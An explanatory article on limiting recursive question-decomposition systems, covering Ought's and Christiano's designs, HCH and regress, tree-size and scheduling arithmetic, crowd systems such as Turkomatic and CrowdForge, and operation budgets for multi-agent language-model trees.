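# Budgets, depth limits and scheduling in systems that split a question among many workers

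## Why a tree of subquestions needs limits

Recursive question answering is a method for answering questions that are too large for one person or one run of a program. Whoever receives the question can either answer it or write smaller questions, each of which goes to another worker with the same choice. Answers go back to whoever asked, until the first recipient can answer the original question.

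Ought, a non-profit that built several systems of this kind, uses a multiplication as the example in its overview *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" She asks a second person "What is 300 × 5019?" and gets back 1,505,700. She asks a third "What is 50 × 5019?" and gets back 250,950. She needs no help with 1 × 5019, so her last subquestion is the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019. A fourth person returns 1,761,669, which she gives as her answer. The two multiplications do not depend on each other, but she cannot write down the sum until she has both answers.

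AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study trees of subquestions because each step is a small piece of reasoning that a person can read and endorse. In a May 2018 talk, Ought argued that people could more easily gain confidence in a system that imitates those steps than in one trained only on results, though this would be "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour.

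A worker is the person or model that handles one piece of the question. The worker's workspace is a record of the question, any notes, and the subquestions so far with their answers. The original question is the root of a tree formed by its subquestions, their subquestions and so on. In Ought's design, a different person handles each workspace for perhaps 15 minutes and sees nothing of the rest of the tree except her question and the answers to her subquestions. This isolation is meant to make workers write down their reasoning, so that a machine might later learn from it. Coding assistants now have a near equivalent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to its Claude Code tool, describes subagents that each do a side task in their own context and return only a summary.

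A worker with a 15-minute session can't read a whole book or copy it into a subquestion. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are references to data that a worker can pass on without reading. If one worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open either number or forward it unopened. Similarly, a worker asked to summarise a book can open the first sentences, find a pointer to the rest and pass that to someone else, so a question of six words can require an enormous amount of work.

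### Finite trees and HCH

Ought writes H for a human worker who has 15 minutes, and f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x, makes at most n calls to H and returns a solution. The simplest procedure uses a single call:

f(x, n) = H(x)

It solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. A second procedure passes the task along a line of workers, each of whom reads what the last one left. For three calls it looks like this:

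f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The number in each bracket is the count of calls still available, and "init" is the blank starting note. Recursion replaces the line with a tree:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

Here H may ask other workers questions, and they may do the same, as long as all of them together make no more than n calls. The multiplication above uses four workspaces, so if each workspace takes one call, splitting it that way fails when n is 3.

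If n has no bound, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first published in 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano meant this as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" and called it an inaccessible ideal. He also defined versions that somebody could build, such as one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm.

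Nobody can run HCH itself. Rafael Harth commented under Christiano's post that there are not infinitely many copies of one human, and that time would have to stop for each human while the tree below him worked. The definition also doesn't always determine a single answer. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, a machine that always returns "42" fits the definition, and so does one that always returns "43". Christiano accepted in the same discussion that when questions form endless chains, a full description of Hugh still allows a whole class of answers, and that ruling out the bad ones takes further work.

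HCH is still useful as the ideal that finite trees approximate, but anyone building a system has to say what happens at a finite n. Ought would like a guarantee that, roughly, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality.

### Regress

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion would end. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do so too. Another commenter, Vaniver, described the simplest failure, where Hugh passes the question on unchanged and builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". This fits the definition of an infinite regress in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, which is a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next.

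Banning workers from forwarding a question word for word would not help much, because they can reword it. One worker might change "What is 351 × 5019?" to "What is the product of 351 and 5019?", and the next might change that to "What do 351 lots of 5019 come to?" Banning rewording as well would do harm, since a clearer wording can be real progress on a hard question. Workers also cannot notice the loop, because each sees only her own workspace and not the chain of questions above it.

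Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in some well-ordered sense. For multiplication, the measure could be the number of non-zero digits. The number 351 has three and 300 has one, and a count that falls at every step must eventually stop falling. For another of Ought's sample tasks, how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, it is hard to think of a measure that would make every useful subquestion smaller than its parent. Vaniver proposed looser habits. Hugh answers what he can and divides what is too complicated. He passes down a number recording the depth of the division, or the whole list of questions above, so that a later Hugh can spot a circle. He may also reply that he could make no progress. These habits would stop many trees from growing forever, but only if every worker keeps to them.

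Even a diligent worker has reasons to keep splitting a question. For hard problems, Ought recommends first asking what approach to take, and only then asking someone to carry it out. Choosing an approach is itself hard, so the worker who receives that question may ask how best to look for approaches. Ought expects this to help, because more effort on the higher-level question can radically change the lower-level plan. But workers can always ask another question of this kind, and each one looks worthwhile to the person asking it.

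It is also impossible to tell in advance, in every case, whether a tree of subquestions will end. Ought notes that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, which means that workers who follow instructions can carry out any algorithm. By Turing's result on the halting problem, no general method can then always determine this from the question and the workers' instructions, so the system has to impose a limit of its own.

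### The size of a full tree

Suppose every worker asks b subquestions and no question may lie more than d levels below the root. Then b is the branching factor and d the depth limit. A tree that uses its full allowance has one workspace at the root, b on the first level, b² on the second and so on:

S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

The derivation in Loyola Marymount University's *k-ary Trees* multiplies this sum by b and subtracts the original. All but two terms cancel, which leaves (b − 1)S = b^(d+1) − 1, and so

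S = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

With b = 5 and d = 6, this comes to 78,124/4, or 19,531 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they take nearly 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Four in five of the workspaces (15,625) are on the lowest level, so the total work depends mostly on the depth limit. Adding one more level raises the total to 97,656 workspaces.

Cutting the work by a fixed proportion helps only briefly, because the tree grows exponentially with depth. Memoization, for example, stores a worker's response to a workspace and reuses it when an identical workspace appears. Ought expects a large gain from it on simple, repetitive steps, but points out that automating even 90% of the steps would not make an exponentially growing tree practical. With five subquestions per workspace, a tenfold saving allows less than one and a half extra levels. In the longer term, Ought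 hoped to use distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce a slow tree's answers and then uses that model as the worker in the next small tree. Ought said this needed machine-learning techniques substantially better than those of 2018, and that some subjects would almost certainly resist it.

A depth limit is easy to program. In Ought's coding tutorial *Recursive amplification*, the program keeps a depth number with each question. At depth 0, the model answers directly. At any greater depth, the program first collects subquestions and passes each one on with the number reduced by one, so every chain of subquestions ends.

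A depth limit does not bound the total work unless something also limits the branching factor, b. Even at a depth of 1, a program that may ask as many subquestions as it likes can ask a million. A human with a 15-minute timer can write far fewer, but 30 subquestions in every workspace, over six levels, still make a tree of about 754 million workspaces. A limit on b alone is not enough either, because the tree can keep getting deeper. The Hugh who forwards his question has a branching factor of 1, and his tree grows by one workspace per level forever. Designers therefore tend to need either both limits or a single cap on the whole tree. OpenClaw, a current program for running AI agents, limits both the depth and the number of subagents that one agent may have active at once. The n in f(x, n) is a cap on the whole tree. It holds whatever the tree's shape, but somebody has to decide how much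 of it each branch may use. Ought's design leaves that to the workers, who distribute a budget over their subquestions.

### Work and waiting

The number of workspaces alone does not determine how long an answer takes. Total work is the time workers spend across all the workspaces in a tree. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it sets the minimum time to finish, however many workers there are. Both ideas come from parallel computing. *Data Oblivious Algorithms for Multicores* (2020) defines work as the total number of operations, which equals the running time on one processor, and the critical path length, or span, as the number of parallel steps.

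Suppose three workers, each with a workspace, are deciding which of two products to buy. The first worker needs 4 minutes to write two subquestions, one about each product, 2 minutes to lay out a comparison and 4 minutes to fill it in once the answers return. One subquestion takes 15 minutes to answer and the other takes 10, so the total work is 35 minutes under any arrangement. If the first worker uses blocking calls, asking about one product and waiting for the answer before asking about the other, the job also takes 35 minutes, and the two extra people save no time. If she sends both subquestions together and then waits for both answers, the job takes 4 + 15 + 2 + 4 = 25 minutes. Asynchronous calls let her keep working before the answers return, so she lays out the comparison in the meantime and finishes after 23 minutes, which is the length of the critical path. Agent software now offers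 the same choice. For example, the subagents in OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* run as background tasks while the main agent keeps working.

A commenter under Christiano's post, cousin_it, imagined a tree with ten levels of people, who each think for one day and put ten questions to the level below. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion workspaces and needs about three million years of labour. The answer arrives in ten days if everyone asks all ten questions at once and there are enough people, but it takes the full three million years if everyone asks one question at a time and waits for the answer. Ought's tutorial notes a drawback of asking everything at once, which is that the answers to earlier subquestions cannot shape later ones. In the multiplication example, the final sum could not have been asked at the same time as the other subquestions because it depends on their answers.

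Waiting for answers creates a problem for human workers that processors do not have. If H's 15 minutes keep running while she waits, the whole tree below her has to finish within them, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Ought considered three solutions. The system can stop her clock, but she keeps thinking during the wait, so the limit no longer caps how long she thinks. It can stop the clock and give the workspace to a fresh worker when the answer arrives, but then anything the first worker did not write down is lost. Or it can require her to specify in advance a simple program that combines the answers, which restricts what she can do with them. Ought preferred the fresh worker. Nobody then sits idle, but somebody has to spend time rereading the workspace at every step.

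The system also needs a scheduler, a rule or program that picks the next workspace and the person who gets it. This problem has a good general solution for processors. According to *Data Oblivious Algorithms for Multicores*, a standard randomised scheduler almost always finishes within a constant multiple of the total work divided by the number of processors, plus the critical path. People are less interchangeable because they must familiarise themselves with each new task. They also cannot do the scheduling from inside the tree because, as Ought observes, each person sees only one workspace.

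We can ask four questions about any system of this kind. What stops the splitting: a depth limit, a budget, a price, or only the workers' good sense? Who or what divides the effort among the branches, and how much information about the question is available at that point? In what order is the work done, and who waits for whom? How many hours of labour and how much elapsed time does the system take, and how much worse are its answers when a limit cuts the work short?

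## Turkomatic: paid crowd workers decide whether to divide or solve

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online market for small paid tasks. Requesters post tasks with a price, and workers choose which ones to do. Most tasks, such as labelling an image, take between a few seconds and a few minutes. In February 2010, the most common payment across 13,449 groups of tasks was three cents. Anyone with a larger job, such as planning a trip, first had to divide it into tasks this small and work out how to combine the results.

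*Turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2011) has the crowd do this planning as well. Workers divide a request written in ordinary language, solve the pieces and assemble the answer. They can divide a piece again if it is still too large, which builds a tree like the ones described above, and the price of a task determines when they stop.

### Price, divide, solve

The researchers called their procedure price-divide-solve. Suppose a requester wants a three-day plan for a family visiting New York, and the system offers ten cents for each task. A worker first judges whether the task is worth the money. Ten cents is too little for a whole itinerary, so she declines to solve it. A worker then divides it into simpler tasks: find a place to stay, choose what to see each day, and explain how to get around. Other workers check the division.

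Each new task goes through the same procedure. One worker may think ten cents is fair for suggesting a hotel and answer. Another may find that choosing three days of sights is still too much, so that task is divided into one task per day. Once all the pieces of a task have answers, a worker merges them into one answer for that task. The merging continues up the tree until the requester has an itinerary.

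To see why a price can end the splitting, suppose a worker wants at least w cents per minute, the system pays p cents per task, and she expects a task to take t minutes. She will solve it if

t ≤ p/w

A worker who is paid ten cents a task and wants at least two cents a minute will accept any task that takes up to five minutes. (Two cents a minute is only $1.20 an hour, but much of the work on Mechanical Turk paid less than the minimum wage.) Splitting ends when every piece takes five minutes or less. The worker only has to guess how long a task will take, so she can apply this test without seeing the rest of the tree, even for questions where nobody could define what makes one "smaller" than another.

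The rule depends on the pieces getting shorter, but a price alone does not stop a worker from rewording the itinerary request and passing it on. The price therefore works only if a checker can reject divisions that don't split the request.

Even when workers divide a task honestly, the pieces can fail to get below the limit if the price is very low. Every worker needs some time to read her task and understand what it is for. If this takes three minutes and the price pays for only two and a half, no piece will ever be small enough. A computer program would keep dividing forever, but on a market the process is more likely to stall, because nobody wants to do the dividing for that money either.

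Accepting a task also shows only that a worker is willing to do it for the price, not that she can do it well. If someone agrees to write a whole itinerary for ten cents, the task is never divided, and the itinerary may be just two lines about the Statue of Liberty. Conversely, if dividing a task pays as much as solving it, a worker may divide a task she could have solved, because writing three headings is quicker than answering the question.

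Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, replicated crowdsourcing pipelines with language models in the workers' roles. Asking whether a task is worth ten cents is harder to use as a test with these models, because they earn no wage and so lack a person's motive for declining. A designer would need another test, such as whether the model can answer the question in one short response.

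### Running without supervision

The same three researchers published a longer paper on Turkomatic in 2012, with two evaluations. They found that the crowd was only partly successful at planning without supervision, and that quality improved substantially when requesters intervened.

A run can fail if nobody takes up a subtask. A computer runs the function calls a program makes, but workers on Mechanical Turk may ignore a task because it is dull, confusing or badly paid. The worker who merges the answers needs all of them, so one neglected subtask can hold up every task above it. If nobody will look up train times for ten cents, the family gets no itinerary, even if other workers chose the hotel and museums days ago.

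The price test does not prevent this. If a worker opens a task and says it is too much work for the money, the system can divide it. But if no one opens the task, the system can't tell whether it is too large, its instructions are unclear, or most of the workers are asleep.

Other builders of crowd systems had the same difficulty. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues (2012) noted that it is often hard to predict how much time and money a task will need, and that somebody has to monitor jobs and reschedule them when workers do not finish. They also pointed out that reducing the delay costs money. A requester can raise the price of a neglected task until someone accepts it, but a higher price also increases the amount of work a person will do in one piece, so it changes when workers stop dividing tasks as well as how long tasks wait.

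Runs can also fail because the divisions drift away from the request. "Explain how to get around" might become "compare the cost of renting a car", and then "list car rental companies in New York State". Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but the family wanted to know about the subway. Checking each division against the task directly above it would not catch this, so someone has to compare the pieces with the original request.

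Turkomatic shows the requester the tree as a diagram while the work is going on, and she can rewrite a task, change a solution or ask the crowd for a new one. She can therefore replace the car rental question before paying anyone to answer it, or reword a task that nobody has taken. Unlike the isolated workers, she knows what the answer is for and can see the whole plan.

The task prices don't include the time the requester spends helping. She may spend an afternoon watching the tree, when the appeal of letting the crowd plan was that she wouldn't have to. Her involvement also makes it harder to tell how well the price works as a stopping rule, because she can see the whole tree and end a branch whenever she thinks it has gone far enough.

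### CrowdForge: stages fixed in advance

CrowdForge, a Carnegie Mellon University system that also appeared in 2011, used the same market but left less of the planning to workers. The requester sets up a sequence of three kinds of task. In a partition task, a worker breaks the job into parts, for example by writing an article's section headings. In map tasks, workers process each part, perhaps by finding one fact each for a section. In reduce tasks, workers combine the results, for example by turning the facts into a paragraph.

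Workers cannot add another round of splitting in this arrangement, so the depth is fixed and regress cannot occur. The worker who writes the outline sets the branching factor by choosing the headings, which determine the number of map tasks. A requester could build further stages into the plan by hand, but the 2011 version did not support recursion.

CrowdForge also prevents neglected tasks from delaying the work indefinitely. Each task has an expiry time, and the system treats a stage as complete when all its tasks are either finished or expired. An article can therefore proceed without a fact that nobody looked up, though the paragraph may be less detailed.

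The designers tested the system by having it write five encyclopedia articles about New York City. An average article took 36 tasks and cost $3.26, or about nine cents a task. They also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers rated each article on a five-point scale. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry on the city scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality. This is modest evidence, since there were only thirteen new articles and the difference in averages was borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the overhead of coordination did not cancel out the benefit of dividing the work.

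In a second test, the designers asked the crowd for a table comparing car models on criteria that matter to a suburban family. The crowd produced it in 54 tasks for $3.70. The designers then looked for one worker to make a similar table alone, but found nobody, even when they offered more than $3.70. So offering more money for an undivided task does not always remove the need to divide it, at least in a market where people expect to work for a few minutes.

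Fixed stages do not protect the plan from a bad worker. A single person wrote the outline for each New York article, and one of the five outlines was bad enough to damage everything that followed. The designers tested a remedy in a separate experiment with an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty workers each wrote an outline, and twenty others each merged three of these into a new one. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose the merged outline 61% of the time. Used routinely, the method would replace one outline task with four (three outlines and a merge). This adds few tasks near the root, where one mistake can spoil a whole article, but many if it is applied to every small division.

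CrowdForge's fixed plan was a drawback when its designers tried to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper story. They first gave workers the paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, which was too much for one task. The designers had to notice the problem and change the plan themselves. They tried several versions before finding one that worked, in which workers read only the abstract and saw an example of a good opening. In Turkomatic, a worker who found the task too large could have said so, and the crowd could have divided it during the run. The full CrowdForge process had 31 subtasks, used 262 judgments from workers and cost about $100.

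### The bill for the whole tree

Turkomatic's price limits what the requester pays for any one task, but the number of tasks depends on how the workers divide the job. Suppose a job would take one person four hours, and every division splits a task into two halves. If workers accept up to five minutes of work for ten cents, the splitting stops after six levels, when each piece takes 3.75 minutes. This leaves 64 pieces to solve, plus 63 divisions and 63 merges. If each pays ten cents, the 190 tasks cost the requester $19.00, before any checks.

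She might try to save money by halving the price to five cents. Workers would then accept only two and a half minutes of work per task, so the tree would need a seventh level. That makes 128 pieces, 127 divisions and 127 merges, for a total of 382 tasks. This is about twice as many tasks as before, and the bill is $19.10.

The bill depends much more on how well the workers divide the task. Suppose the price is again ten cents, but workers write three subtasks each time, with so much overlap that each takes half as long as its parent. The tree still stops at six levels, and every piece is still worth ten cents to the person who solves it. But there are now 729 pieces, 364 divisions and 364 merges, so the requester owes $145.70 for the same itinerary. No worker has been overpaid, and none could see the total from her own task. To cap the total, the requester would need a budget for the whole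 tree, such as the one Christiano proposed.

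## Christiano's operation budget: handed down and partly returned

Christiano's budget is part of meta-execution, his proposal for building a more capable agent out of many copies of a simpler one. Each copy is a worker in the sense used above. The system gives the first copy a question such as "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" rather than asking any copy directly what to do. The first copy looks for an answer by opening pointers and sending smaller questions to other copies.

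The first worker starts with a fixed number of operations, say 10⁹. Viewing an object or sending a message uses one operation. A worker who asks a subquestion must also transfer part of her own budget to the recipient, who can use it to view objects and ask questions of her own. The recipient may return any unused operations with her answer. A worker with no operations left must reply at once, but she can use her reply to ask for more and explain why she ran out.

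A budget of a billion operations suits software, since one person taking a minute per operation would need about 1,900 years without sleep to use it up. Christiano had in mind a digital agent that anyone can copy freely, but the rule works just as well with human workers and a budget of 100.

Christiano published *alba*, code for ALBA, the larger scheme for training an aligned AI system that includes meta-execution. A person can take the worker's place by typing commands such as "view", "ask" and "reply". He wrote the code to specify exactly how the scheme would work, and he warned that the scheme was still theoretical and had deal-breaking problems. The code therefore gives precise rules but no evidence of how well anyone works under them.

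### A worked trace

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the root worker has 100 operations for the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Replies don't count against this budget, because a worker who has run out of operations must still be able to reply. The root worker asks the three subquestions from the earlier example, one after another.

| Subquestion | Cost of asking | Grant | Used | Returned | Root's balance afterwards |
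|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 1 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 87 |
| 50 × 5019 | 1 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 74 |
| The final sum | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 69 |

The whole tree has used 31 operations, 3 for asking and 28 in the workspaces below. If no worker had returned unused operations, the root worker would have had only 27 left after the same work.

Returned budget is available only to later questions. Because the root worker waits for the first product before asking for the second, she can grant the returned operations again, and a starting budget of 44 would have been enough for all three grants. If she asked for both products at once, she would wait less but need 62 operations up front.

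### Why the tree must end

Call the first grant B. At any moment, add the operations that workers have already spent to the balances of all the open workspaces. At the start, this sum is B. When a worker views an object, her balance falls by one and the amount spent rises by one. When she asks a subquestion with a grant of g, her balance falls by g + 1. One operation counts as spent, and the other g become the balance of the new workspace. When a worker replies, her leftover operations either move to the asker or disappear. None of these steps increases the sum, and no balance can fall below zero, so at every moment

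operations spent ≤ operations spent + all balances ≤ B

Every view and every question uses one operation, so the whole tree can contain at most B views and questions combined. Each question gets one reply, and the root worker gives one more at the end, so there are at most B + 1 replies. The tree therefore ends after at most 2B + 1 steps, or 201 in the illustration.

Asking a question has to use up some of the budget. If it didn't, Hugh could forward his question unchanged, together with his whole budget, and the tower of Hughs would never end, even though total use stayed at zero and within the limit. When each question uses one operation, the tower stops after a billion levels, though the whole budget is wasted. Any other action that a worker could repeat without using the budget could also go on forever.

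The proof bounds the number of steps but not the time they take. A worker who opens a workspace and leaves it idle delays everyone above her, however much budget she has left. A budget in minutes, such as the one in Ought's later system Mosaic, addresses this more directly.

Builders of language-model agents have since proved similar results. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) require that an agent's own resource use plus the budgets of the agents directly below it never exceed its budget. They show by induction that the whole tree stays within the root's budget, even with retries, which draw on the same budget. Each budget has six parts, including tokens, tool calls and seconds, and the rule applies to each part separately. They add up the seconds even for agents that run at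 the same time, so that part of the budget limits the agents' combined running time rather than the elapsed time.

Talluri and colleagues' software checks the plan before the first model call and rejects it if the grants are too large. A program cannot check a whole tree in advance under Christiano's rule, because workers choose the subquestions and grants as they go. But Christiano's charge for asking guarantees that every run is finite, which Talluri and colleagues have to assume.

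### Where the accounting can go wrong

The proof also relies on knowing in advance how much of the budget a step will use. An operation always uses one unit, but a call to a language model uses an unpredictable number of tokens. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that the total is available only after the call has finished, so a monitor can prevent the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. They tested budgets on 50 research topics with a team of three agents. In one run, an agent with a grant of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule in these runs, even though this agent exceeded its grant, because the rule refers to the grants themselves, which never added up to more than the team's total. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, reduces the problem by capping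 each response at the number of tokens left.

Concordat also takes each agent's allowance out of its parent's budget, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could grant −30 and end up with 130. The developers fixed this in the next release. In the proof above, g must be zero or more for the same reason.

Returning unused budget creates a further risk when workers go silent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a coordinator with a budget of two payments that grants one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the confirmation gets lost, so the system gives up on A and takes back the grant. B receives the returned grant and makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three, one over budget.

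Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep a grant charged until the system has proof of what happened, or to write it off for good. A timeout alone never makes it available again. This protects the limit but can leave budget locked up in a branch that has achieved nothing. A requester on Mechanical Turk could face the same choice if a worker accepted a task and disappeared. If she pays someone else to do it and the first worker then submits an answer, she may owe both of them money.

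### A budget compared with a depth limit

Suppose the root worker has 10⁹ operations, and every worker asks ten subquestions and divides what remains equally among them. Each grant is slightly less than a tenth of the grant one level up, so a worker gets 99,999,999 operations on the first level, 9,999,998 on the second and 8 on the eighth. A worker with 8 operations can't ask ten more questions. She could ask a few, but the workers on the ninth level would have almost nothing to spend. With this branching factor, the budget therefore acts much like a depth limit of nine.

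A chain can go far deeper on the same budget. If every worker views nine objects, asks one subquestion and passes on everything she has left, each level uses ten operations and the chain can reach 100 million levels.

Deep chains are sometimes useful. In one of Ought's examples, a worker finds the length of a list. She asks whether the list is empty and, if not, what remains after removing the first item. She then asks for the length of the shorter list and adds one. Each item adds a level, so a list of 1,000 items needs about 1,000 levels. If each level takes ten operations, the job takes about 10,000, a tiny fraction of 10⁹. But a depth limit of nine would end it after about nine items. Workers could instead cut the list in half each time, which handles 512 items in nine levels. But someone has to think of that method, and many step-by-step procedures have no such shortcut.

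A budget also restrains a wide tree, which a depth limit alone does not. In other cases, a depth limit protects better. It stops the forwarding Hugh after nine steps, while a budget lets him use a billion operations first. Neither can distinguish his chain from the useful one that measures a list.

Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a team of four kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A limit on levels of subquestions might not have caught this, because two agents can exchange messages indefinitely without adding a level. Christiano's rule would have stopped them, because every message uses up an operation, including a follow-up to an existing agent.

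*AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that spend money on a person's behalf, uses both limits. The tree of agents can be at most five levels deep unless the user changes this number, and each sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget. When an agent needs approval, the person receives the request with the chain of agents above it, which the depth limit keeps short enough to read.

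### How much to grant

Whoever asks a subquestion has to set its budget before anyone has worked on it. She can make a reasonable guess for 50 × 5019. Guessing is harder if she asks why a character in a novel did something, because the answer may be on the first page or may require piecing together evidence from every chapter.

Ye and Tan suggest three ways to split the budget initially. The asker can grant operations in proportion to each subquestion's estimated difficulty, or equally if she can't estimate it. The workers can also request amounts and let a coordinator decide, with caps to stop them from claiming too much. In each case, the asker keeps a reserve of perhaps 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With 100 operations and a reserve of 10, an equal split gives each of the three arithmetic subquestions 30. If the asker thinks each multiplication is four times as hard as the sum,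 she grants 40, 40 and 10.

Ye and Tan also put unused budget into a shared pool, so what one branch saves can go to another that needs more. Under Christiano's rule, leftovers go only to the worker who asked the question. If she has no use for them, she can pass them up with her own answer, but by then a worker in a distant branch may have run out of budget and answered. A shared pool is more flexible, but it needs someone who can compare requests from different parts of the tree, which isolated workers cannot do.

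#### Granting too little

A worker who runs out of budget has to reply with whatever she has. The asker can then accept the partial answer, give up on the subquestion, or try again with a larger budget.

Retrying uses many extra operations if the work starts from scratch each time. Suppose a subquestion needs 12 operations and the asker, who does not know this, starts with a grant of 1 and doubles it until it is enough. The grants of 1, 2, 4 and 8 all run out, which wastes 15 operations, and the worker then uses 12 of the 16 in the next grant. Asking five times takes another five operations, so the total is 32, compared with 13 for a single sufficient grant. Not counting the operations for asking, doubling never uses more than three times what the subquestion needs. But if workers on every level restart their subquestions this way, the factor applies again at each level, and over six levels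 it could multiply the number of operations by as much as 729.

Christiano's design can avoid this problem. In ALBA, a reply comes with a pointer to the agent in the state it had reached when it answered. The asker can send her next message to that agent, which remembers its work so far, and transfer more operations to it. The subquestion above would then use at most 17 operations, including the messages. With human workers, a new person would have to continue from the notes, so the saving would be smaller.

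The asker also has to decide whether a request for a larger budget is justified. The worker knows more about the problem, but she may overestimate how close she is to finishing. Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending, tested GPT-5.4 on coding tasks with a starting budget of 50,000 tokens each. It concluded that models that could do the coding were poor judges of when their own work justified more spending, and that someone or something else should control that spending. Ramp has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits Christiano's rule that the worker can ask for more and only the asker can grant it.

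The asker sees only the reply, not the work behind it. Ought describes a "reflect" command that would give workers a pointer to the tree of workspaces. The asker could then have a worker find out how much budget a subquestion had used and on what kinds of operations. This investigation would also use some of her budget, so it makes sense only when the request is large.

#### Granting too much

A generous grant is risky even if unused operations come back, because nothing forces the recipient to be economical. A worker with 90 operations may check an answer three times, or split a question she could have answered herself and pass parts of it to someone who does the same. The grant is best understood as the most the asker is prepared to lose on one subquestion. If the asker gives 97 of her 100 operations to the first multiplication and that branch uses them up without producing an answer, she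 has 2 left for everything else.

An experiment by Ye and Tan gives some idea of how tighter limits affect answers. A pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, attempted 70 programming problems twice. In one condition, the pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular messages about how much of each remained. In the other, it had no token limit and up to six rounds. Under the tighter limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37. The drop in solved problems was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real loss.

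None of the limited runs can have reached the 50,000-token budget, because the variance that Ye and Tan report for them is too small. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the messages or both. This suggests that telling workers about a budget may change their behaviour well before they run out. It also limits memoization, which can no longer treat two workspaces as the same if they differ only in their remaining budget.

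#### Spending on the approach

A worker can also spend part of her budget finding a good method. Ought's example is the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" The worker first asks for a few ways to approach it, receives five, and then asks someone to apply each one.

Suppose the root worker has 100 operations and grants 15 to the question about approaches, and all 15 are used. Asking that question and the next takes one operation each, which leaves her 83 to pass on. The worker who receives them uses 5 to ask about the five approaches separately and can give each one 15. If the root worker had picked a single approach herself, she could have given it 99. Five rough estimates that agree may be more convincing than one careful estimate, but not if 15 operations are too few to complete any of them.

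The root worker must make this choice before she knows whether planning will help. If her own method would take 80 operations and a 20-operation search finds one that takes 30, she saves many operations. If the search finds nothing better, she can't carry out her original plan, because the search and the 2 operations for asking the two questions leave her only 78 of her 100. The budget at least ends the regress of questions about how to look for approaches, since a worker who uses 90 operations on method has only 10 left for the bathtub question.

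### Ought's version and workspaces that stay open

Ought adopted the rule in its taxonomy and credited it to Christiano's ALBA code. Ought's budgets limit calls to human workers. An asker sets the maximum a subquestion may use, and when the answer returns, the system deducts only what was used from the asker's balance.

If the worker waits for each answer before asking the next question, this gives the same result as Christiano's transfers. If several subquestions are open at once, the system also has to reserve each allowance when the worker asks the subquestion. Otherwise, a worker with 100 calls could allow three subquestions 50 each, and the tree could make 150 calls before any were deducted from her budget.

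Ought also considered a design in which workspaces stay open after the first answer. A question such as "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts with the answer "I don't know", and a series of workers each either improve the answer slightly or pass. When somebody changes an answer, the system sends the change up to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, meaning another worker should revisit it. When somebody rewords a subquestion, the system marks the subquestion's workspace as stale. A careless answer does less harm because later workers can correct it, but the work has no natural end.

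Ought offered only a "best guess" at how a budget should work here. Each new workspace would receive a small part of its parent's budget, which workers could spend on improving the workspace or pass further down. The parent could increase the amount later, which would mark the workspace as stale so that someone could use the extra budget. Workspaces could still return unused budget.

For example, a worker might divide the question about cars into the number of households and the average number of cars per household, with 5 operations for each. The first answer is precise enough to use. The second, "between one and three", is too vague, so a worker on the root question grants that subquestion another 20 operations. A worker reopens its workspace, sees the earlier notes and narrows the range, and the root answer becomes stale in turn. Nobody had to guess at the start which subquestion would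 be harder, and the first 5 operations were not wasted.

This arrangement ends only if every visit to a workspace uses some of the budget, even when the worker passes. If passing used no operations, the system could go on showing people finished workspaces forever. Parents and children could also send the same few operations back and forth, with each budget increase marking a workspace as stale and each pass returning the operations. If each visit uses one operation, the earlier proof still applies, and the number of visits cannot exceed the first grant.

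The system must also choose which workspace someone should work on next. In the earlier design, a worker who asked a question had to wait for its answer, so the next step was always clear. Now any workspace might benefit from more work. Ought thought that cycling through the workspaces might be enough to reach good answers eventually, but that the choice of workspace could greatly affect efficiency.

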